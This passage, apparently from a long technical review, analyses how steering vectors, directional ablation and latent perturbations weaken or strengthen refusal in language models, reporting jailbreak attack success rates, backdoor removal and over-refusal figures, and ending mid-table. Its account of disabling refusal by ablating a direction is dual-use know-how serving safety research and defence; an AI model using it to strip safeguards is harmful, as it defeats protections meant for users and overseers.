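If steering weakens refusal by damaging the model generally, the effect should depend on the length of the added vector and hardly at all on its direction. Random vectors of equal norm should weaken refusal as much, reversing the vector should make no difference, and coherence and knowledge should decline along with refusal. If steering weakens refusal because the added vector has a component that opposes refusal, the effect should depend on direction, and reversing the vector should increase refusals. The effect should also appear at strengths that leave other abilities intact, and the model should refuse fewer harmless requests as well.

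Random vectors probably affect refusal more through general damage than through alignment with the refusal direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's cosine with any fixed direction is typically about 0.016. At k = 0.75, this shifts the score in the example by about 0.01, while the denominator lowers it by 0.06. Korznikov and colleagues compared their 30 most harmful features with the refusal direction, which is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests, scaled to length one. The average cosine was 0.027, so they rejected simple alignment with that direction as the main mechanism.

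But length can't fully explain even these results. MMLU scores barely fell at the revised strengths, and different random vectors of the same length worked on different requests. Korznikov and colleagues averaged random vectors that had each worked on one request into a single vector of the same length. In the first version's tests, this raised compliance on unseen requests about fourfold on average, though much less in some models. Averaging cancels whatever the vectors don't have in common, so the successful ones probably shared some content that weakens refusal, even if it lies outside the standard refusal direction.

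Xiong and colleagues studied vectors that a developer might use. One makes Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B more compliant, and another makes them write in JSON, a structured data format. On 400 harmful requests without any jailbreak, the compliance vector raised the attack success rate (ASR), the share of prompts that get a harmful answer, from 2 to 38.5 per cent in Llama-3-8B. That isn't very surprising, since they built the vector by contrasting refusals with compliant replies. The JSON vector raised the ASR from 0 to 11.5 per cent in Llama-2-7B, which is more interesting because that vector came from formatting instructions alone.

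The steered and unsteered models' predictions differed most over the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal usually begins. Xiong and colleagues take this as a sign that steering makes the model less likely to start with a refusal. However, they measured the difference on harmful answers that another model had already written. After the first few tokens of such an answer, even the unsteered model has compliant text to continue, so the difference would shrink whatever its cause.

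### Overlap with the refusal direction

The most direct evidence for an opposing component comes from Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They audited Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. For each model they built nine steering vectors, for behaviours such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and applied them with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. They tested the steered models on the JailbreakBench requests, both in plain form and with two simple jailbreak templates. Prefix injection dictates how the answer should begin, and refusal suppression forbids typical refusal wording.

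On plain requests, steering usually changed the ASR by less than 15 percentage points. With the templates, it raised the ASR by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the behaviour. The meaning of the behaviour was a poor predictor of the effect on safety. Steering towards sycophancy generally made the models less safe, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AIs made them safer.

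The cosine between the steering vector and the refusal direction was a much better guide. For each vector, Li and colleagues calculated how fast the ASR changed with the multiplier:

slope = (ASR at 1.5 − ASR at −1.5) / 3

They then regressed this slope on the cosine. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the slope that the cosine explained. The last column shows how much the average change in ASR shrank when they subtracted the refusal component from the steering vector before adding it.

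| Model | R², plain requests | R², prefix injection | R², refusal suppression | Reduction after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 11% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 25% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 19% |

Steering with vectors that pointed away from the refusal direction raised the attack success rate (ASR), and steering with vectors that pointed towards it lowered the ASR. Negative multipliers roughly reversed these effects. In the Qwen models, vectors that pointed away from the refusal direction also led to fewer refusals of harmless requests, while those that pointed towards it led to more. We would expect these results if a steering vector affects refusal through its component along the refusal direction.

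The design makes the case look stronger than it is. Each regression has only nine points. The slope also subtracts the result at −1.5 from the result at 1.5, so general damage that is the same in both directions cancels out, and the regression could not have detected it.

The regression also doesn't account for length. Li and colleagues found that the ASR responded more steeply to the cosine in larger models and concluded that larger models are more sensitive. But they didn't scale their multipliers to the norm of the residual stream or make the steering vectors equally long, so the steeper response could partly come from longer steering vectors.

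A steering vector's cosine with the standard refusal direction can explain most of the variation, yet subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes only about a fifth of the effect. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, and that later layers may rebuild the subtracted component. If vectors that oppose the standard refusal direction also tend to oppose the others, the cosine would predict the harm even if the component along the standard direction didn't cause most of it.

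Their check for general damage is less convincing. They report that scores on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, were virtually unchanged. Yet Llama-2-7B lost up to 8.5 points on MMLU, and each Qwen model's TriviaQA score stayed the same to one decimal place across all six steering conditions in their table. Such exact agreement would be odd if steering had been active during that test. Later work that steered Qwen2.5-7B and 14B at the same or a neighbouring layer found changes of up to 9.5 points.

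### Learning what to remove

That later work is Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, which appeared in August. Instead of subtracting the known refusal direction, their method, CAST, learns a unit vector b for each steering vector v, subtracts the component along b and restores the original length:

ṽ = v − (b·v)b

v* = ṽ · ‖v‖/‖ṽ‖

Training adjusts b so that, on harmful requests, the steered model is at least as likely as the unsteered one to produce typical refusal tokens, such as "cannot". It does this under two constraints: predictions on prompts about the target behaviour must stay close to those under the original vector, and refusals of harmless requests must not increase. The weight on each constraint rises when the constraint is broken and falls when it is met.

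Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The ASR figures below are averages over these vectors with a multiplier of 1, on plain requests and under six jailbreak attacks, three of which were not used in training. The last column compares how far the corrected and original vectors shifted the target behaviour, as scored by GPT-4o, and includes results for both signs of the multiplier.

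| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction subtracted | CAST | Steering effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% | 104.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% | 112.6% |

The correction removed almost all of the safety loss from steering in Llama and made the Qwen models safer than they were without steering, while keeping most or all of the intended effect. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, refusals rose by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model. Both constraints help keep this increase small, and without them refusals of harmless requests rose by about 50 points in one Llama test. At higher strength, the correction was only partial. With the corrigibility vector and a multiplier of 1.5, the attack success rate of prefix injection in Llama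 was still 12.5 points above the baseline, compared with 47.2 points for the original vector.

Because v and v* have the same norm, length alone can't explain the difference in safety. General damage to the model doesn't explain it either, since both sets of vectors reduced Llama's mathematical ability by about the same amount, yet only the corrected vectors preserved its refusals. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, steering lowered Llama's score by 3 to 7 points with the original vectors and by 4 to 7 points with the corrected ones.

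Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful component is separable from the useful one. Their formula permits more than separation, however. Take any unit vector u at an angle φ of less than 90 degrees to v, and let b be the unit vector at right angles to u in the same plane. Then

v = ‖v‖(cos φ · u + sin φ · b)

Subtracting the component along b leaves ‖v‖cos φ · u, and restoring the length gives ‖v‖ · u. CAST can therefore turn v into any vector of the same length within 90 degrees of it, including one with new content that supports refusal. An ASR below the unsteered level suggests that CAST did add such content. The experiment shows that there is a safer vector with the same length and nearly the same effect. This is enough for a developer who needs a safer vector, but it is weaker evidence that the original vector contained one distinct harmful part.

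The directions learned for different behaviours are partly similar, with cosines between 0.24 and 0.84. In Qwen2.5-7B, a sycophancy vector raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 10.6 points, and subtracting the average of the three directions from it reduced that increase to 4.7 points. Using a direction learned for that vector instead brought the ASR to 5.5 points below the baseline. Before correction, even a vector that only makes answers shorter raised the ASR by 8.0 points.

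Xiong and colleagues propose the simpler remedy of including harmful prompts in the data used to build the steering vector. In preliminary tests, this made compliance steering less damaging to safety and kept its benefits on harmless requests.

Results at opposite multipliers show that an opposing component explains the change in ASR well in Qwen2.5-7B but not in Llama-3.1-8B. Half the difference between the changes at α and −α estimates the part that depends on the sign, and their average estimates the part that doesn't. In Qwen2.5-7B, under refusal suppression, the original vectors changed the ASR by +24.1 points at a multiplier of 1 and by −13.1 at −1, so an estimated 18.6 points depend on the sign and 5.5 don't. In Llama-3.1-8B, under an automated jailbreak attack called AutoDAN, the changes were +29.9 points at 1.5 and +23.6 at −1.5, so an estimated 3.2 points depend on the sign and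 26.8 don't.

Refusal in Llama probably breaks down when the residual stream moves far enough either way along certain directions, so the effect would depend on both the size and the direction of the move. General damage to the model is a less likely explanation for why steering either way harms refusal, because the corrected vectors nearly eliminated this harm in Llama without reducing the loss in its math performance.

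### Controls for a sound test

The most important control is a set of random vectors with the same norm as the steering vector, added at the same layer and tokens. Neither Li and colleagues nor Li and Kasneci report one, so their results don't show how much of the added ASR any vector of that length would have caused. A single random vector isn't enough, because if the true compliance rate is 5 per cent, a test on 100 requests has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is as large as some of the differences at issue. Differences between vectors from unrelated prompts, as in the plateau experiments, would be a stricter control than uniformly random directions. Rescaling the steered stream to its original norm would also show how much of the harm comes from weakening later writes.

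Steering can reduce refusal because part of the steering vector opposes the refusal direction, or because adding the vector damages the model whichever sign it has. Testing the vector at several strengths with both signs can distinguish these causes. Some of the strengths should leave scores on MMLU or a similar test unchanged, since a drop in refusal at those strengths is hard to attribute to general damage.

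Incoherent answers need their own category because papers count them differently. If 100 answers included 40 refusals, 10 harmful answers and 50 incoherent ones, Korznikov and colleagues would report 10 per cent compliance, because they count incoherent answers as safe. Li and colleagues would report 20 per cent, because they exclude them. The choice hardly affected the audit, where nearly every test had less than 5 per cent incoherent answers, but it could matter a great deal at c = 2.

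Finally, developers need to test refusal with the steering switched on, using both harmful and harmless requests. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating these tests whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. The tests should include jailbreak attacks. In Qwen2.5-14B, Li and Kasneci's original vectors raised the attack success rate by only 1.4 points on plain requests at a multiplier of 1, but by 36.7 points under the AutoDAN jailbreak attack.

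## Removing the refusal direction

Steering can unintentionally weaken refusal when part of the added vector opposes the refusal direction. Directional ablation deliberately weakens refusal by deleting a vector's component along that direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested ablation on 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction whose removal made the model answer harmful requests that it normally refused. Adding the same direction made the model refuse harmless requests. Ablation hardly changed most benchmark scores, but it lowered scores on TruthfulQA.

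Later studies have reproduced the effect but interpreted it differently. One direction is enough to control safety refusals in the models tested so far, but other directions can also control them, and refusals for other reasons depend partly on different directions.

### Ablation as a change of direction

If r is the refusal direction, scaled to length one, ablation replaces a vector x with

x′ = x − (x·r)r

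Ablation keeps only the part of x at right angles to r. If the cosine between x and r is c, ablation therefore multiplies the norm of x by √(1 − c²) and rotates x by arcsin|c|.

| Cosine with r | Norm kept | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 5.7° |
| 0.2 | 98.0% | 11.5° |
| 0.4 | 91.7% | 23.6° |
| 0.7 | 71.4% | 44.4° |

Ablating the refusal direction r changes a vector's direction far more than its length, unless the vector already points strongly along r. If c is the cosine of the angle between the vector and r, then for small c ablation turns the vector by about c radians but shortens it by a fraction of only about c²/2. At c = 0.2, the vector becomes 2 per cent shorter, which gives later writes about 2 per cent more weight. Normalisation removes the difference in length before the next sublayer reads the vector.

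Ablation also requires no choice of strength. Doubling x doubles x′, and replacing r with −r leaves x′ unchanged. Adding a vector to induce refusal does require a choice of length. Arditi and colleagues point out that the unscaled difference between the harmful and harmless averages already has a suitable length, because it is the distance between the two averages. Adding this difference moves the average harmless vector exactly onto the average harmful one. Researchers who scale the direction to length one must find a coefficient for each model. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used coefficients of 2.5 for Llama-3-8B, 15 for Qwen-7B and 100 for Gemma-2-9B to make the models refuse nearly everything. Differences in the length of the models' vectors probably account for much of this range.

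Ablation sets a vector's component along r to zero, but that component can be nonzero even for harmless requests. Suppose it averages 10 for harmful requests and 6 for harmless ones. Ablation moves a typical harmful vector by 10, although a move of 4 would make it match the harmless average along r, and it also moves a typical harmless vector by 6. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that the component should be measured from a reference point such as the harmless average instead of from the zero vector. In one of the ten models they studied, a recurrent network from the RWKV family, plain ablation produced nonsense, but the text stayed coherent when they used the harmless average as the reference point. They found that ablation was a much stronger intervention in that network than in Llama 2. The cosine between r and vectors from ordinary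 text is therefore as important for side effects as the cosine between r and vectors from harmful requests.

### Concept cones

Averaging harmful and harmless vectors yields one direction per layer and token position, but other directions might also work. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used optimisation to search for them in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The optimised directions controlled refusal about as well as the averaged ones, or better, and had smaller side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, the TruthfulQA score was 61.1 without intervention, 52.8 after ablating the averaged direction and 56.7 after ablating the optimised one. Across seven models, using the optimised direction instead of the averaged one reduced the loss in TruthfulQA score by about 40 per cent on average. Some of the side effect that Arditi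 and colleagues saw therefore came from how they estimated the direction, not from the loss of refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They call such a region a concept cone. It contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ

in which the b's are perpendicular unit vectors and the λ's are zero or positive, but not all zero. The sign condition matters because a negative coefficient would make one part of the combination work against another. Take a vector with a component of 3 along b₁ and 3 along b₂. Ablating the direction halfway between b₁ and b₂ removes both components. Ablating b₁ alone leaves the 3 along b₂. Ablating the direction of b₁ − b₂, which lies outside the cone, removes nothing, because the two components cancel in the dot product.

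Every model tested had cones of up to five dimensions. The cones became less reliable as dimensions were added, because more of the 256 directions sampled from each cone had little effect. Reliability fell faster in small Qwen models than in large ones. Vectors in the 14B model have 5,120 entries, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5B model, so the larger model may have room for more directions that affect refusal separately.

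Perpendicular directions need not be independent in their effects. If r and v are at right angles, then

r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x

so ablating v leaves the component along r intact at that point in the network. But later sublayers read the altered vector and may write something different along r. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B with the averaged direction and an optimised direction perpendicular to it. On 128 harmful requests, ablating either one reduced the other's presence in later layers.

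The researchers therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the residual stream unchanged at every layer examined. Several refusal directions came close to meeting this condition. Each was weaker than the one before, but their effects added up when the researchers ablated them together, which suggests that they act on different parts of the refusal mechanism. Adversarial text added to a prompt could also suppress one of these directions, and it obtained harmful answers to 36 per cent of requests, so the extra directions are not just artefacts of editing vectors by hand. All the searches used the same target answers, which the researchers had generated with the averaged direction, so they may have missed mechanisms that differ more.

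*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) shows how these results fit with the original finding. For safety refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one direction was enough for both addition and ablation, and using more gave no further control. Yet different ways of extracting the direction gave distinct vectors that worked about equally well, so a single direction can be sufficient without being unique. Instructing the model to decline harmful requests did not protect it from ablation.

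### Different reasons for refusing

A model may also refuse because a question is incomplete, because it lacks an ability, or because it mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one. Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Safety and content-policy refusals formed one cluster, and refusals over missing abilities or unclear questions formed another.

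Steering along these directions nevertheless had similar effects. The test set contained 200 prompts, chosen so that each unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. With strong steering, Gemma refused 92 to 100 per cent of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100 per cent of the harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers used. Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B behaved much the same, except that the direction for incomplete questions had a weaker effect in both. The wording of the refusals varied with the direction. Directions from questions that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human, while those from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

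Part of this similarity comes from the comparison itself, because all directions look alike once the model refuses nearly everything. Joad and colleagues also report a similar trade-off at lower strengths, which is better evidence of similarity. They explain it with sparse autoencoder features. Many of these features are shared by several categories, while others are specific to one style or subject.

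Ablation generalised less well than addition, possibly because only addition has an adjustable strength. If two category directions have cosine c, adding a vector of length α along one also adds αc along the other, so a larger α can make up for imperfect alignment. Ablating one direction leaves 1 − c² of a refusal component that lies wholly along the other, and this fraction can't be adjusted. At c = 0.5, addition still adds α/2 along the other direction, but ablation leaves three quarters of the component in place.

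Joad and colleagues report their ablation results inconsistently. According to the text, ablating the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of about 30 to 50 per cent for unclear or unsupported requests. In their table for a pooled test set, ablating the same direction reversed only 1.8 per cent of refusals in Gemma, 14.1 per cent in Llama and 12.5 per cent in Qwen, which is hard to reconcile with the near-elimination of safety refusals. Ablating a direction averaged over all the categories reversed between 70 and 87 per cent. Both sets of results suggest a shared component, but they differ on how much of it the safety direction captures.

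Wang and colleagues instructed models to refuse every request and found that ablating the safety direction did little to stop these refusals. They also extracted five directions for this general kind of refusal, but ablating them had almost no effect in Llama and made Qwen's answers incoherent. They conclude that general refusal has a richer geometry than safety refusal. However, they took the safety vectors from the end of the prompt and the general ones from the end of a finished answer, when the model had already refused or complied. The failure to control general refusal may be partly due to where they extracted the vectors.

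The distinction matters to developers who want to reduce over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests that sound harmful. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) examines over-refusal in Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as translating sensitive text or judging its sentiment. The over-refusal direction differed from task to task, and the average of these directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests. Ablating the harmful-request direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 per cent but reduced over-refusal by less, so it is a poor remedy for over-refusal. Steering with a separate direction for each task eliminated over-refusal and affected refusals of harmful requests less.

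### What post-training changes

How a developer trains a model to refuse affects the geometry of refusal as well as its strength. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (September 2026), Nguyen, Dras and Naseem trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate good answers. Reasoning-augmented SFT adds, before each answer, an explanation of why the request is safe or harmful. ORPO, a form of preference optimisation, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

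To compare refusal vectors between models and layers with different stream norms, Nguyen and colleagues divided each one by the average norm at the same layer:

normalised gap = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ / average ‖h‖

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average vectors for harmful and harmless prompts. A distance of 5 between them in a stream of norm 20 gives 0.25, as does a distance of 50 in a stream of norm 200. The average norm is probably a better scale for comparison in Llama than in Gemma, where last-token norms vary much more.

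In Llama and Qwen, the gap under SFT and ORPO peaked partway through the network and then declined, while under reasoning-augmented SFT it rose gradually. Gemma's ORPO version instead had its largest gap in late layers. In all three models, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than to the direction from reasoning-augmented SFT. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) on two sets of jailbreak prompts and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the models refused.

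| Model | Training | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, StrongREJECT | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
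| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO gave the lowest attack success rate in every model, although its lead over reasoning-augmented SFT on StrongREJECT was within the margin of error in Qwen. Reasoning-augmented SFT refused far fewer harmless prompts than ORPO in Gemma and somewhat fewer in Qwen. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the training objective, because ORPO needs paired answers and so used 11,179 examples, while the other methods used 20,000. The ORPO models may also be safer partly because they are less capable. On a 200-question sample of MMLU, where guessing would score 25 per cent, Llama scored 28.5 per cent when trained with ORPO and 35.5 per cent when trained with SFT.

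Nguyen and colleagues also steered models towards refusal. In Gemma with reasoning-augmented SFT, this cut the attack success rate by 18.8 points at the layers with the largest normalised gap, but by only 5.8 at the layers with the largest causal effect on refusal. They take this as evidence that recognising harm and carrying out a refusal happen at different depths. Vector length could also explain the difference, because the less responsive layers were later in the network, where vectors are usually longer, and the same coefficient may have turned those vectors less.

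They conclude that no method they tested distributed refusal widely while also preserving the model's abilities and keeping its behaviour correctable by small edits. They tested jailbreaks and additive steering but not ablation, so a low attack success rate in the table doesn't show that a model would still refuse after a direction was removed.

### Measuring how concentrated refusal is

The normalised gap measures how far apart harmful and harmless requests are, not how many directions separate them. For the latter, Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, uses stable rank. Subtract the average harmless vector from the vector of each harmful prompt, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix. If σ₁ is the largest singular value of this matrix, then

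stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

If the squared singular values are 90, 5 and 5, the stable rank is 1.1, and almost all of the difference lies along one direction. If they are 40, 30 and 30, the stable rank is 2.5. Multiplying every vector by the same number doesn't change the stable rank, so it needs no correction for the norm of the residual stream. In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, the stable rank was only about 1 to 3 on sets of 60 harmful prompts.

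Labunets traces this concentration to the repetitive openings of refusals in training data. Let t be the first token of the refusal that the model should give, w_t its row of the unembedding matrix, and p_k the probability that the model currently gives to token k. To reduce the loss, training pushes the final vector in the direction

w_t − Σ p_k·w_k

If every refusal begins with "I", the term w_t is the same for every harmful prompt, so training pushes all their vectors in a similar direction. More varied openings make the directions of these pushes more varied. The matrix that records the target tokens has a stable rank of 1/f, where f is the fraction of refusals that use the most common opening. The stable rank is 1 if all refusals begin the same way and 16 if sixteen openings are equally common. The model's predictions and the unembedding reduce this variety before it reaches the internal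 vectors.

To test the idea, Labunets fine-tuned versions of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with refusals that began with between 1 and 16 different tokens. Among versions that refused about 60 per cent of the time, those with more varied openings had higher stable ranks, and ablating a single direction removed less of their refusal. Developers could easily try varying the openings, but the evidence comes from one model with a billion parameters and from ablating one direction at a time. Labunets considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence.

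Stable rank doesn't predict vulnerability on its own either. Labunets compared released checkpoints of one model from successive training stages. The base model rarely refused. After SFT, it refused nearly all the harmful prompts and had a functional refusal direction. Ablating the refusal direction removed much less refusal at that stage than after the later rounds of preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, even though the stable ranks were similar.

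### Building refusal that survives a partial failure

Having several refusal directions doesn't protect a model if suppressing one is enough to disable refusal. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, call this a fail-open design. They found that ablating one direction sharply raised attack success in four models. Six kinds of jailbreak prompt also weakened that direction in the residual stream, by up to 83 per cent. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two methods of selecting the neurons most important for refusal in four models. The selections overlapped by only 3 to 6 per cent, yet either was enough to install refusal. This shows that refusal can be created in many ways, but not that a finished model can still refuse after one mechanism is disabled.

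Coalson and Hong defend against this removal by training the model's spare refusal mechanisms. They find a direction that refusal depends on, remove it while the model processes harmful training prompts, and train the model to refuse anyway. They then find the direction that the new refusals depend on and repeat the process with all the earlier directions removed as well. A separate term in the loss keeps answers to harmless prompts close to those of the original model. Two earlier defences, ReFAT and DeepRefusal, also trained models to refuse while a direction was ablated, but they did not accumulate directions over successive rounds. Latent adversarial training is less specific because it lets an adversary choose the perturbation within a size limit.

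Across five models and six jailbreak attacks, the method cut the average attack success rate to 1.6 per cent, a reduction of 90 to 97 per cent depending on the model. The models still complied with 88.5 per cent of harmless prompts on average, but that figure may be too high because some of the training prompts came from the same two collections as the test prompts. These results concern attackers who can only write prompts. Someone with the weights could search for the new directions too, so for open models the method probably makes removing refusal harder but not impossible.

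Developers can also monitor for harmful requests without relying on the refusal direction. *Minionese* (2026) describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, who extracted separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. They found that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) extends this work to attacks spread over several messages. In most settings, harmfulness directions separated the examples better than directions based on whether the attack succeeded, and the two kinds of direction were only weakly aligned. The success-based directions may reflect refusal only in part, so this is an indirect comparison between harmfulness and refusal. It still suggests that a monitor should track harmfulness rather than refusal.

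## Latent adversarial training and the size of its perturbations

Coalson and Hong's defence trains a model to refuse while particular directions are missing from its vectors. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead uses an optimisation procedure, called the adversary, to search for a change to the internal vectors, in any direction, that makes the model misbehave. The developer then trains the model to behave well despite that change. Usually the only restriction is a limit on the change's length. A change of a given length may barely turn a long vector but overwhelm a short one, so the effect of the same limit can differ greatly between layers and models.

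### The two nested optimisations

Let h be the stream vector at some layer, δ the perturbation that the adversary adds to it, and E the limit on the length of δ. Let L(h + δ, y) be the loss on a good answer y when the rest of the model continues from h + δ. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used the objective

minimise over the weights: the maximum of L(h + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ E

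This version is untargeted, because the adversary only pushes the model away from the good answer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a targeted version for language models. Its adversary looks for the δ that minimises L(h + δ, ỹ), where ỹ is a specific harmful answer.

In both versions, the adversary finds δ by projected gradient descent. For the targeted version, the steps are:

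1. Run the model on a harmful prompt, record h and start with a small or zero δ.
2. Compute the loss on the harmful answer from h + δ, and its gradient g with respect to δ.
3. Replace δ by δ − ηg, where η is the step size.
4. If δ is now longer than E, shorten it to length E without changing its direction.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then hold δ fixed and update the model's weights to make the good answer more likely.

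If E is 6 and a gradient step gives δ = (6, 8), which has length 10, the projection in step 4 returns (3.6, 4.8).

Casper and colleagues wanted models to withstand failures that developers hadn't foreseen, such as new jailbreaks or trojans (hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off). Searching all possible prompts for such failures is impractical. Latent adversarial training instead searches over internal vectors, where it can follow gradients and reach states that no prompt would produce. The method doesn't assume that a real attacker can edit these vectors.

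### The first results

Casper and colleagues compared LAT with ordinary adversarial training and with random perturbations of the same norm. In image classification, LAT gave all the best trade-offs between accuracy on normal inputs and robustness. In Llama-2-7B-chat, where they perturbed layer 4 of 32, LAT removed trojans better than adversarial training on one dataset and worse on another. Some runs of every method made a trojan harder to remove. They did not test jailbreaks.

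They also reported that the size of the perturbation was hard to interpret or to choose on principle. Because the entries of a vector can have very different typical sizes, they tried a distance that corrected for this, but saw no clear difference in the results. They had tried several limits in each experiment, so a correction that mostly rescaled every distance would have made little difference. As a safeguard, they also clipped the perturbed entries to the range of the unperturbed ones in the same batch. This probably restricted the perturbations little in Llama-2-7B, because massive activations are already present at layer 4 and stretch at least one end of the range far beyond ordinary entries.

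Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed several layers at once, each with its own limit on perturbation size, and only at the prompt's token positions. They combined LAT with refusal training and with adversarial training on the input embeddings. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
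| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR (a second model rewrites the prompt) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the answer) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (an optimised string of tokens) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG (a stronger optimised string) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot examples with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell from 63.8 to 61.3 per cent. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the combined method was at least about as robust as R2D2, an earlier defence that trains on GCG attacks, and needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the automatic judge sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, so the true attack success rates may be lower. They also found that untargeted LAT did about as well as the targeted version against some attacks and much worse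 against others.

Targeted LAT also helped to remove five backdoors (another name for trojans) whose triggers the defenders didn't know. Ordinary preference training mostly failed to remove them. In tests of unlearning, which tries to delete dangerous knowledge from a model, LAT made the knowledge harder to restore. Retraining on two examples closed 60 per cent of the gap to the original model when LAT had been used, compared with 75 per cent when it hadn't. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

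### What a fixed limit allows in degrees

The perturbed vector h + δ can lie anywhere in a ball of radius E around h. If E is smaller than ‖h‖, the vector in this ball that points furthest from h lies where a line from the origin just touches the ball's surface. At that point δ is perpendicular to h + δ, so the origin, h and h + δ form a right-angled triangle in which h is the longest side. Therefore

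largest turn = arcsin(E/‖h‖)

For E = 6, this gives:

| Norm of h | Largest turn | Norm after that turn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.9° | 8.0 |
| 15 | 23.6° | 13.7 |
| 20 | 17.5° | 19.1 |
| 60 | 5.7° | 59.7 |

To turn the vector as far as possible, the adversary must also shorten it. A vector of norm 10 shrinks to norm 8, which gives every later write 25 per cent more weight. The adversary could instead keep the direction and change the norm to anything between 4 and 16. A norm ball therefore mixes the angular and magnitude perturbations that Vardhan and Teja separated.

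If the perturbation limit E is larger than ‖h‖, the ball of allowed vectors around h contains the origin, so the adversary can choose any direction for the perturbed vector. The next sublayer receives a normalised copy of that vector, so its input may keep nothing of the original.

### One configuration in four models

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) used LAT as a baseline in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, with the same settings for two Gemma 2 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The adversary perturbed the input embeddings and the residual stream at layers 8, 16 and 24, with a perturbation limit of 6.0. It took 16 gradient steps with a step size of 0.001, and training ran for 500 steps.

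The meaning of the limit depends on the norms at those four places. Measurements from other models, which earlier sections reported, give a rough guide:

| Vectors | Typical norm | Largest turn at E = 6 |
|---|---|---|
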